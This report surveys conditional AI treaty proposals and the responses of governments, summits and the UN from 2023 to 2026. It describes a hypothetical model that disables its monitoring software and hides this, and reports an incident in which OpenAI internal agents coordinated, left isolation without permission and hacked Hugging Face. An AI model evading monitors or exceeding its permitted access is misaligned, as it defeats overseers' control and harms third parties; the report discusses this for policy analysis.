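# How governments and the United Nations have responded to proposals for a conditional AI treaty

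## What a conditional AI treaty is and what counts as a response to one

A conditional AI treaty is an agreement between states whose main obligations take effect only when a defined trigger occurs, such as a test result or a serious accident. Until then, the parties mostly monitor and test AI systems. In most versions, the trigger requires them to pause the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. No treaty of this kind is in force. The first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

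A conditional AI treaty is meant to prevent loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Experts disagree about how likely that is and how soon it could happen, and some think it could end in human extinction. Calls for international agreements multiplied after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and many were for an immediate cap or ban on the most advanced models. A conditional treaty would require less at the start. A government that thinks the danger is remote could sign and carry on as before, while one that thinks it is close would get a promise that everyone will stop in time.

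Before the treaty proposals, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers recommended "if-then commitments" in the journal *Science* in 2024, and AI companies now write much of their own safety policy in this form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that tightens security, limits who can use its model and monitors that use in real time if the model can meaningfully help novices to make biological or nuclear weapons. A company can rewrite its own policy, but under a treaty, states would make the commitments instead of companies.

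Such an agreement needs four parts: a trigger, which is the event or finding that brings the duties into force; a person or body that judges whether the trigger has occurred; a consequence, which is what the parties must then do; and verification, which is how states check that the others keep their word. A text can easily contain one of these without the rest. For example, it may name a dangerous level of AI ability without attaching a duty to it, or set up a body of experts whose findings bind nobody. Checking for all four parts is a quick way to tell a treaty design from a statement of concern.

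### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The proposal that gave the idea its name comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to reduce risks to human survival by informing public debate. Its director, Otto Barten, published the first version in TIME on 15 November 2024 and aimed it partly at the incoming Trump administration. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders "once we get too close to loss of control". Barten proposed that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, decide when that point has been reached, because they know how to run such tests and are not part of the companies. He conceded that the decision would be difficult for anyone to make.

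*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) developed the article into a list of provisions the following March. The design starts with a compute threshold. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and regulators can count the specialised chips that supply it because they come from a few manufacturers. A developer that crosses the threshold comes under supervision but does not have to stop. Accredited private auditors may check the developer's security and risk management, while a safety institute or another public body tests the model during training, with access to its inner workings.

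If the institute determines that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the states in the treaty must make sure that development pauses. Ideally the rule would cover military as well as civilian models. Unlike several rival proposals, Scholefield and colleagues' proposal does not exempt a joint international laboratory from its limits.

The paper also leaves the compute threshold for the institutes to choose. The thresholds in the treaty proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. The worked example below therefore borrows from two precedents the paper cites. The European Union's AI Act puts models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a special risk category, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. The company and its test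 results are invented.

The company rents a data centre for a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the treaty, the data centre's owner reports how much compute its customers use, so the authorities can see when the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the way through. The national safety institute tests the unfinished model at intervals it has approved. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the testers find that the model can disable the software that monitors it and hide that it has done so. They ask the company for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, showing that the yearly chance of losing control of the model is under 1 in 10,000. The company's argument depends on the monitoring that the model has just defeated. The institute estimates that the chance is closer to 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, and declares the risk unacceptable. The government of the country where the chips are located then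 orders the run to stop, with half of the planned compute unused. Other parties to the treaty monitor the site's power consumption, compare records of chip sales and, if they suspect cheating, request an inspection.

The risk estimate is the weakest part of this scenario. No existing test yields a probability such as 1 in 1,000, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The estimate would be an expert judgement, and small differences in the ceiling would decide whether some runs continued. Barten's article suggested a ceiling of 0.002% a year, or 1 in 50,000, which he also took from the nuclear industry. An institute that put a model's risk at 1 in 20,000 would let the run continue under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figure but stop it under Barten's.

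The proposal is also unclear about who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but their next sentence makes the pause depend on the institutes determining that it does. In many hard cases, an institute will not be convinced either way, and the run would then stop under the first wording but continue under the second. The difference matters because test results can be inconclusive. Luca Righetti, a researcher they discuss, points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. The treaty may seldom trigger a pause if the institutes have to prove danger, but it may do so all the time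 if developers have to prove safety, since nobody yet knows how to prove it.

The paper's provisions leave it to states to halt development, although its summary gives the institutes "authority to pause development". For the most sensitive tests, an institute may get access only to models from its own country. The American institute and the Chinese institutions would then each judge their own country's models, and each side would have to accept the other's verdicts.

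### Bans that start at once, and how they end

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, published a very different design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It targets superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP from the day it takes effect, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To make cheating hard, states would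 have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 top-end AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities.

If testers never found anything alarming, development would continue under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty but stay banned under the MIRI draft. The two designs overlap a little, because the MIRI draft also has a conditional clause, which lets its technical body pause a permitted run if monitoring turns up worrying abilities or behaviour.

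Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause AI development because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so a treaty that waits for evidence may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, they argue, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which takes far more intrusive measures. Waiting also lets chips spread and makes secret facilities more likely. They add that a fixed compute threshold becomes less restrictive over time, because better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP can achieve what used to take 9 × 10²⁵, so an institute that kept its threshold unchanged would allow increasingly strong models.

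These are good arguments, and the reply is mostly political. Barten argued for a conditional treaty on the grounds that many people find an immediate global pause unpalatable. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists what might create it: a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or policymakers who come to appreciate the danger. In practice, the ban also depends on a trigger, which nobody has defined in advance. MIRI suggests that in the meantime the United States and China begin with modest steps such as secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs. The choice between the designs depends on whether a clear warning would come before the dangerous model, and whether governments would believe it.

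A ban that starts at once also needs a rule for ending. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a years-long record of success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, but leave the details open. In July, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate and found none with specific criteria for its own end. Their terms on ending mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

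Finke's comparison of possible exit conditions also applies to entry triggers, since an exit condition ends restrictions in much the same way that an entry trigger starts them. A fixed date is easy to verify but gives little indication of whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research tracks the danger better, but states will find it harder to agree that it has happened. Companies with money at stake would also try to meet the condition formally without meeting its purpose, and under a conditional treaty they would have the same reason to stay just short of the trigger. Finke suggests that restricting AI by what it can do might make a separate exit rule unnecessary, but sees no definition of ability yet that companies could not game in these ways.

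The other way for a state to escape its obligations is to withdraw. Finke would let a state do so on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, which is also the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice. The notice period probably matters more for a conditional treaty than for a ban, because a conditional treaty's heaviest duty takes effect when a leading country has the most to lose by stopping.

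### Automated AI research as a trigger

Several researchers now see automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as the development a treaty should monitor. Each improvement in the systems would speed up the research that produces the next, which could compress years of progress into months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development work that AI did on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The paper also cites estimates that, once automation was complete, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. A shortage of computing power for experiments,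 for example, may well slow it, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. It still concludes that, because progress could outrun normal policymaking, governments must prepare in advance and activate the preparations as evidence comes in, which is how a conditional treaty would work.

In *Idea*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) sketches how activation might work. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when AI had crossed a threshold marking the start of this acceleration. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and hold a convention on what to do next, and other countries could take part if they verifiably paused too. The plan has little detail on verification and centers heavily on the United States, but it includes a trigger, a body to judge whether it has been met, and an action that follows.

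In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 AI researchers about where to draw the line. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), but researchers doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One complained that the more concrete the line, the less it has to do with the danger. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model to the public would miss automated research, since it happens inside the company first. A threshold for training compute might also miss it, because a laboratory can automate a great deal of research by running thousands of copies of a model it has already trained.

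Some companies' safety policies do cover automated AI research. Amazon's, for example, lists it among its critical capability thresholds. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty does not make it a trigger, and Scholefield and colleagues mention AI development only as one of the abilities that evaluators might test for. In November 2024 Barten wrote that all current AI was far below the level of loss of control, so signing the treaty would have no downside for the time being. But by September 2026 Chan and colleagues had described an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A government that signs such a treaty now has to consider that the trigger could be met soon.

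### What binds a state

A text's legal form determines whether it obliges a government to do anything. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, can decide the UN's own affairs but can only recommend action to states. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI by resolution, which did not commit any government to act on the panel's findings.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. A treaty on frontier AI must include China and the United States, and either could block the Council from imposing a pause on it.

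A treaty binds the states that ratify it, which means they formally consent to its obligations, usually some time after signing. But much of what governments have agreed on AI is soft law, the legal term for voluntary resolutions, recommendations, codes of conduct and standards. Some of the researchers Scholefield and colleagues reviewed think nothing firmer is feasible in the near term.

Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state may withdraw from a treaty as the text provides or with the consent of all the parties. If the text has no exit clause, withdrawal is generally not allowed unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state can sometimes argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. This rule is an advantage for a conditional treaty that its supporters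 might make more of, because a government would struggle to argue that the parties did not foresee a trigger named in the text.

### Four grades of response

Official responses to the idea fall into four grades. A government or international body has adopted it if it has agreed to a text with all four parts or formally proposed one for negotiation. It has borrowed in part if its text contains some but not all of the parts. The leaders' call of September 2026 belongs in this grade because it requests a body that convenes states at capability thresholds, so it has a trigger, but the consequence is a meeting. A government or body has ignored the idea if it had a suitable occasion to take it up and produced a text with none of the parts. It has rejected the idea if it has refused, in words or by its vote, either a conditional treaty or a broader kind of agreement that would include one.

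"Borrowed" here means that a text contains an element of the proposal, whether or not the element came from it. Compute thresholds appeared in European law, and capability thresholds in company policies, before Barten's article, so a diplomat who writes one into a declaration may never have heard of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Support for a related idea does not count as a response. The Global Call for AI Red Lines of 2025, for example, asked for outright prohibitions, which apply whether or not any trigger has occurred.

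Governments seldom name the proposals they are responding to, especially those from small nonprofits, so most of the evidence is indirect: the wording of declarations, votes, the mandates of new bodies, and ministers' requests in speeches. Silence is the hardest evidence to interpret. UN negotiators often work by consensus, so a single objection can keep a phrase out of the final text, and the text will not show who objected or whether anyone proposed the phrase. Some bodies have no mandate to recommend a treaty, and some governments may be discussing one in private. This report therefore grades a text that leaves out triggers as "ignored" and no worse, unless a related statement or vote justifies a lower grade. Refusals are easier to grade, even when they are general, because a government that opposes any global governance of AI has also rejected a conditional treaty.

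## 2023–2024: thresholds enter official texts without consequences

Almost all the official texts of 2023 and 2024 predate Barten's article of November 2024, so governments could not have accepted or refused the Conditional AI Safety Treaty by name in them. But in those two years governments began to write about thresholds, pauses and an international agency for AI, and their wording gives a fair idea of how much they were prepared to promise.

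### The Security Council in July 2023

The Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023, with the United Kingdom in the chair. Two speakers mentioned things a conditional treaty would need. UN Secretary-General António Guterres talked about a new UN body for AI, and China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, talked about the ability to halt the technology.

Guterres told reporters in 2023 that he would react favourably to an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. He was more guarded in the Security Council, where he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate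 Change as models that could inspire it, according to the record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

The aviation body sets safety standards that national authorities then apply, while the climate panel summarises research and cannot oblige anyone to do anything. A conditional treaty would need something like the IAEA for verification. Guterres wanted the new entity to run "internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", but he did not choose between the models or name any event that would trigger its powers. The body that the General Assembly created in August 2025 looks most like the climate panel. Guterres also said AI would be harder to govern than nuclear technology because powerful models were already widely available, AI tools could move around the world leaving very little trace, and private companies led the field.

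In the UN's English record, Zhang wanted to ensure that humankind could "press the pause button at critical moments". China Daily (2023) printed "stop button". He spoke in Chinese and both versions are translations, so the choice of word shows little about what he meant, though "pause" suggests that work would resume. He was talking about testing AI systems throughout their life cycle, and he did not say who would press the button or what would make a moment critical. In the same speech he defended each country's right to govern AI according to its own conditions, and attacked states that obstruct the technological development of others. A government with those views would probably accept being able to pause its own systems much more readily than it would accept a foreign or international body that could order it to.

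Mozambique's speech came closest to calling for a conditional treaty. Its deputy foreign minister, Gonçalves, said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, it would be crucial to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use. He also described AI models as "self-programming machines" in a continuous loop of self-improvement, which is close to describing automated AI research. That was an exaggeration in 2023, and he used it to argue for stronger governance in general, not as the condition for a treaty.

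Meeting Gonçalves's condition would only start a negotiation, not trigger duties that states had already accepted, and negotiations can take a long time. The Council of Europe's drafting group worked on its AI convention from 2022 to 2024, even though most of the states involved were on good terms.

Ecuador went further than Mozambique at the meeting and asked for a legally binding framework without waiting for evidence. Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom were much less ambitious. Russia opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and doubted that the subject belonged in the Council. Its objection would rule out an international judge, though perhaps not a treaty like Barten's, which leaves the testing to national institutes. The United States recommended voluntary guidelines and its own draft declaration on military AI, and the United Kingdom promoted the summit it was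 planning for the autumn. China was the most receptive of the five permanent members, and Zhang said that many of Guterres's proposals deserved study, but none of the five endorsed a new agency. The meeting ended without a decision.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that nobody yet had standards, or even best practices, for testing frontier systems for misuse and safety. He argued that any sensible regulation would have to start with the ability to evaluate a system for a given capability. Without such standards, a treaty written in 2023 would have had no agreed way to determine whether its trigger had been met.

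### Bletchley: shared concern, separate policies

Testing was a large part of the agenda at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The declaration's main value to supporters of a treaty is probably that both the United States and China agreed to it.

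The governments accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and listed "unintended issues of control" among the possible causes. That is a strong statement for a text that both China and the United States supported, but the commitments are much weaker. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each country would set its own policies in response, and these might differ with national circumstances and laws. They would cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They also said that frontier AI companies had a particularly strong responsibility to test their systems, and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure dangerous capabilities.

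The declaration contains no threshold and does not mention automated AI research. It has none of the four parts of a conditional treaty, so its grade is "ignored", though that label is harsh because the text came out a year before Barten's article.

### Seoul: what the ministers promised

The first multilateral text to deal with thresholds for frontier AI came six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the short *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). On the second day, 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), which contains the work on thresholds. Mexico and New Zealand joined the Bletchley countries, while Brazil,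 Ireland and China dropped out. The statement therefore lacked China, one of the two countries that a treaty cannot do without.

Near the end of their text, the ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia. Together they would identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. Their "ambition" was to have proposals for consideration before the next summit, in France. That summit took place in February 2025 and produced no such thresholds.

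The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release on the summit, made this sound firmer. It said that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", including agreeing when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. The ministers never called the thresholds shared. Their wording would allow either common thresholds for all 27 countries or different ones for each, and they committed only to a plan for proposals that would be considered later.

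The ministers gave two specific examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. One was the ability to help non-state actors meaningfully in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. A safety institute could at least try to test for these, whereas Bletchley's "issues of control" had been too vague to test.

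A model that adapts itself sounds a little like automated AI research, but the condition about permission excludes the usual case, in which a company gives permission by deliberately setting its models to work on designing their successors. The ministers did not mention that case. They recognised a role for governments in setting up frameworks for frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which leaves out models that a company uses only internally to speed up its own research. The sentence on thresholds does not repeat this limit, so the proposals could have covered internal models, but nobody wrote them.

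If a company in one of the 27 countries found that its new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and decided to release it with weak safeguards, the statement would class this as a severe risk without appropriate mitigations. But no minister promised to stop the release or the training of the next model, or even to tell the other governments. The statement gives AI safety institutes useful jobs, such as sharing test data and drafting testing guidelines, but does not give them the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also has no provision for states to check on each other. It contains only the beginnings of a trigger, one of the four parts of a conditional treaty, so it barely earns the grade "borrowed in part".

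At the same summit, companies went further than governments by attaching a consequence to thresholds. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But the commitments were voluntary, and the companies would set the thresholds and judge their models themselves.

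### The advisory body: no agency for now

Guterres had told the Security Council that he would begin by convening a board of experts on the options for governing AI. In October 2023 he appointed this board, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its terms of reference allowed it to make detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency. Its 39 members served in a personal capacity and are unlikely to have agreed on much at the outset. They included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk; and Zeng Yi, a Chinese researcher who had warned the Security Council of human extinction in July 2023.

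*Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), published on 19 September 2024, considers recommending an agency but concludes that "we are not recommending this action currently".

They reasoned that an agency that monitors, verifies and enforces needs legal obligations to enforce, so a treaty would have to come first. The consultations had also persuaded them that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with such powers, and that member states had little interest in "an expensive new organization". They decided to stick to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

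They also chose to focus on near-term dangers, and the experts they consulted were much more worried about some of these than about loss of control. In a survey of 348 AI experts from 68 countries, 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation, while fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own.

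The members qualified their refusal by writing that if the risks of AI become "more serious, and more concentrated", states might need to consider a stronger institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement. They seem to have been undecided about how strongly to put this. They wrote in the executive summary that the case against a bigger institution "may change" if risks become more acute, but in the corresponding paragraph of the main text that it "will change".

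The members then suggested that states might begin a formal process if any of three thresholds were met: a prospect of somebody developing uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems, the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or signs of an emerging "superintelligence" in AI systems. They added that no system at the time showed such signs.

Supporters of a conditional treaty could quote this passage because it contains a real trigger, or at least three candidates for one, but the rest of the design is missing. Crossing a threshold would lead to a "formal process", which might produce a treaty, which might set up an agency. Member states would decide whether to begin. A scientific panel, which the report also recommended, could commission research on the question but would not rule on it. The agency might set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance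 and coordinate emergency responses, but its listed functions include no explicit power to stop a training run. The report therefore uses the trigger to start a negotiation, much as Mozambique had done.

The thresholds are also too loose to apply. The report gives no test for an "uncontainable" system. The OpenAI agents that got out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face in 2026 might well qualify, or they might count as an ordinary security failure that the company later fixed. A treaty needs a judge to settle such disputes, and the advisory body did not name one.

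Automated AI research is not among the thresholds, though it could lead a laboratory to two of them, an uncontrollable system or superintelligence. But those thresholds would be crossed only once such a system existed, and the purpose of monitoring automated research is to get a warning while there is still time to act.

The members recognized this problem in general terms, conceding that because AI is fast, autonomous and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge might make any response too late. They proposed to keep assessing the science and keep talking so that the world "is not surprised". That would not by itself make the world ready to respond, and one of the members' own precedents shows how slowly arms control can move. By their account, the effort to ban chemical weapons began with the Hague Convention of 1899 and ended with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

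A more useful precedent is the set of limits scientists agreed on in 1975 for gene-splicing experiments. The riskier an experiment seemed, the stricter the containment it needed. In effect, the limits prohibited the most dangerous kinds if nobody could guarantee containment. This worked like a conditional agreement because the rule was in place before anyone proposed the experiment. However, it was not a treaty, and hundreds of billions of dollars did not depend on the biologists' next result.

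The advisory body's argument against copying the IAEA is better. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and states control much of the supply. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected weaponised AI to be neither. Supporters of compute thresholds would reply that training a frontier model also depends on scarce specialised chips and on data centres that are very hard to hide. The members came close to granting this in a footnote, noting that the most advanced systems were becoming more expensive even as the cost of any given system fell. The nuclear analogy may fit AI in general poorly but the few companies at the frontier reasonably well.

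Guterres had wanted an agency but fully supported the recommendations. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, also a member of the advisory body, told reporters at the launch that "it's not saying that we would never need something like that". ABC News reported that the body wanted the possibility of an agency studied.

### What the Global Digital Compact kept

The UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out. The compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted by resolution, so it is soft law. In it, governments committed to setting up a scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on AI governance. These commitments match the advisory body's first two recommendations, although the compact dropped the proposal that the dialogue meet twice a year. The compact also includes weaker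 versions of other recommendations. Instead of creating a global fund for AI, for instance, states asked the Secretary-General to suggest options for voluntary financing.

The compact does not mention an agency or the conditions under which states might need one. This is weak evidence of hostility, because diplomats had been negotiating the compact for months and three days was not enough time to digest a hundred-page report. The compact could include the panel and the dialogue because the advisory body had published an interim report in December 2023 and the ideas were already in circulation.

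The loss of the risk thresholds matters more. In the Seoul declaration, reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, leaders looked forward to the advisory body's final report. The advisory body then suggested "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions" as an early priority for the UN's dialogue, which would have moved the Seoul work into a forum that included China. But the compact set up the dialogue without giving it that task. It asked for human oversight of AI in general terms and did not mention automated AI research. The panel might have judged whether a trigger had been met, but the compact set no trigger, so "ignored" is the fairest grade.

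The Security Council returned to AI on 19 December 2024, under an American presidency, a month after Barten's article was published. The debate largely repeated the themes of July 2023. According to Digital Watch's summary, *9821st meeting* (2024), Guterres said that AI was outpacing efforts to govern it. Speakers worried about cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and growing inequality, and many called for international cooperation.

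### A duty to consider a ban

The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding international treaty on AI from these two years. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it that day. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

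Unlike the Bletchley, Seoul and UN texts, the convention has some form of all four parts. The trigger is a use of AI that conflicts with the convention's values, and each party judges for itself whether that has happened. The consequence is a duty to consider a moratorium. Parties must also report periodically on how they carry out the convention, which provides limited verification.

Each piece is very weak, though. A government has to assess the need for a ban only if it finds a use incompatible, and it can then decide against one. The convention also leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. The article grades as "borrowed in part", but most importantly for a treaty on frontier AI, the borrowed parts address a different problem, since they cover uses of AI and set no threshold for what a model can do.

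The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Automated AI research on unreleased models would therefore mostly fall outside its scope.

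## 2025 to mid-2026: treaty drafts appear and the United States rejects global governance

The first detailed drafts of a treaty on frontier AI were published in 2025. The paper that developed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty came out in March, and MIRI's draft, which proposed an immediate ban, followed in November. By then the focus of the summits that began at Bletchley had shifted from safety to investment, and a new American administration opposed global governance of AI on principle.

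### Paris drops the thresholds

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the next summit, the AI Action Summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. The closing statement, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), does not contain the word "threshold". The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Their priorities include wider access to AI, jobs and energy use. The only risk they promise to keep addressing is the risk to the integrity of information, and they do not mention loss of control or automated AI research.

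The ministers in Seoul had only stated an ambition, so nobody broke a promise in Paris. The host's other priorities were enough to end that ambition, and no government had to vote against it. The Paris statement contains none of the four parts of a conditional treaty and is graded "ignored".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that organisations participating in the summit had to present new security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. He added that the newly released *International AI Safety Report* was discussed in a back room, and that delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

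Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement, including China, France and India, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, are also not on the list of signatories. At Seoul, the United States had supported the ministers' statement and China had not.

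A British government spokesperson quoted by the Law Gazette said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated the point about clarity in a letter to another peer that July, adding that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. By this account, Britain wanted a stronger text. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", but ministers' answers to Parliament a year later suggest that this concern did not lead the government to propose a treaty.

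The United States gave no official reason. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the Americans had asked for a statement that did not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text mentions the UN and the environment several times but never existential risk. If the Times was right, Washington got only that one of its three requests, although the French may have left existential risk out anyway.

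The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Vice President JD Vance told the summit he was not there to talk about AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Vance had left by the time President Emmanuel Macron gave his closing address, according to the German broadcaster DW. Macron also wanted to cut red tape, but said in the address that trustworthy AI still needed regulation.

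The change went well beyond one summit. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the G7 leaders' statement on AI that year does not contain the word "safety". Kraus assigns much, but not all, of the responsibility to the Trump administration. France had begun planning its summit before Trump's election, and in late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules for general-purpose models, while the French start-up Mistral was trying to catch up with its American rivals. A different American president might therefore not be enough to bring the thresholds back.

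Kraus describes how Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and how the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The United States also told its institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The changes matter for a conditional treaty because Barten wanted these institutes to judge when to pause. An institute that must also protect American companies from foreign rules is a less convincing judge, especially to China.

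### A deadline for red lines

On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

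More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. They include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and so did the Chinese AI company Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Several serving legislators have signed, but no government has.

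Red lines need no trigger, but in practice they can resemble a conditional treaty. One of the organisers' examples is a ban on developing systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A developer may learn that a model has such an ability only by testing it, and a positive result would halt development much as a trigger would. The organisers also cite OpenAI's policy of halting development of any model with a critical level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

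The same example is the closest the organisers come to a rule on automated AI research. Like the Seoul ministers' wording, it does not cover research that a company has authorised. Elsewhere the organisers warn that superhuman programming ability could accelerate AI progress, but they give this as a reason to hurry.

Their suggested timetable is more modest than their headline demand. They hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the next AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and that the UN's Global Dialogue would define clearer ones in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. Even on this schedule, talks would only have begun by the end of 2026, and enforcement would have come later.

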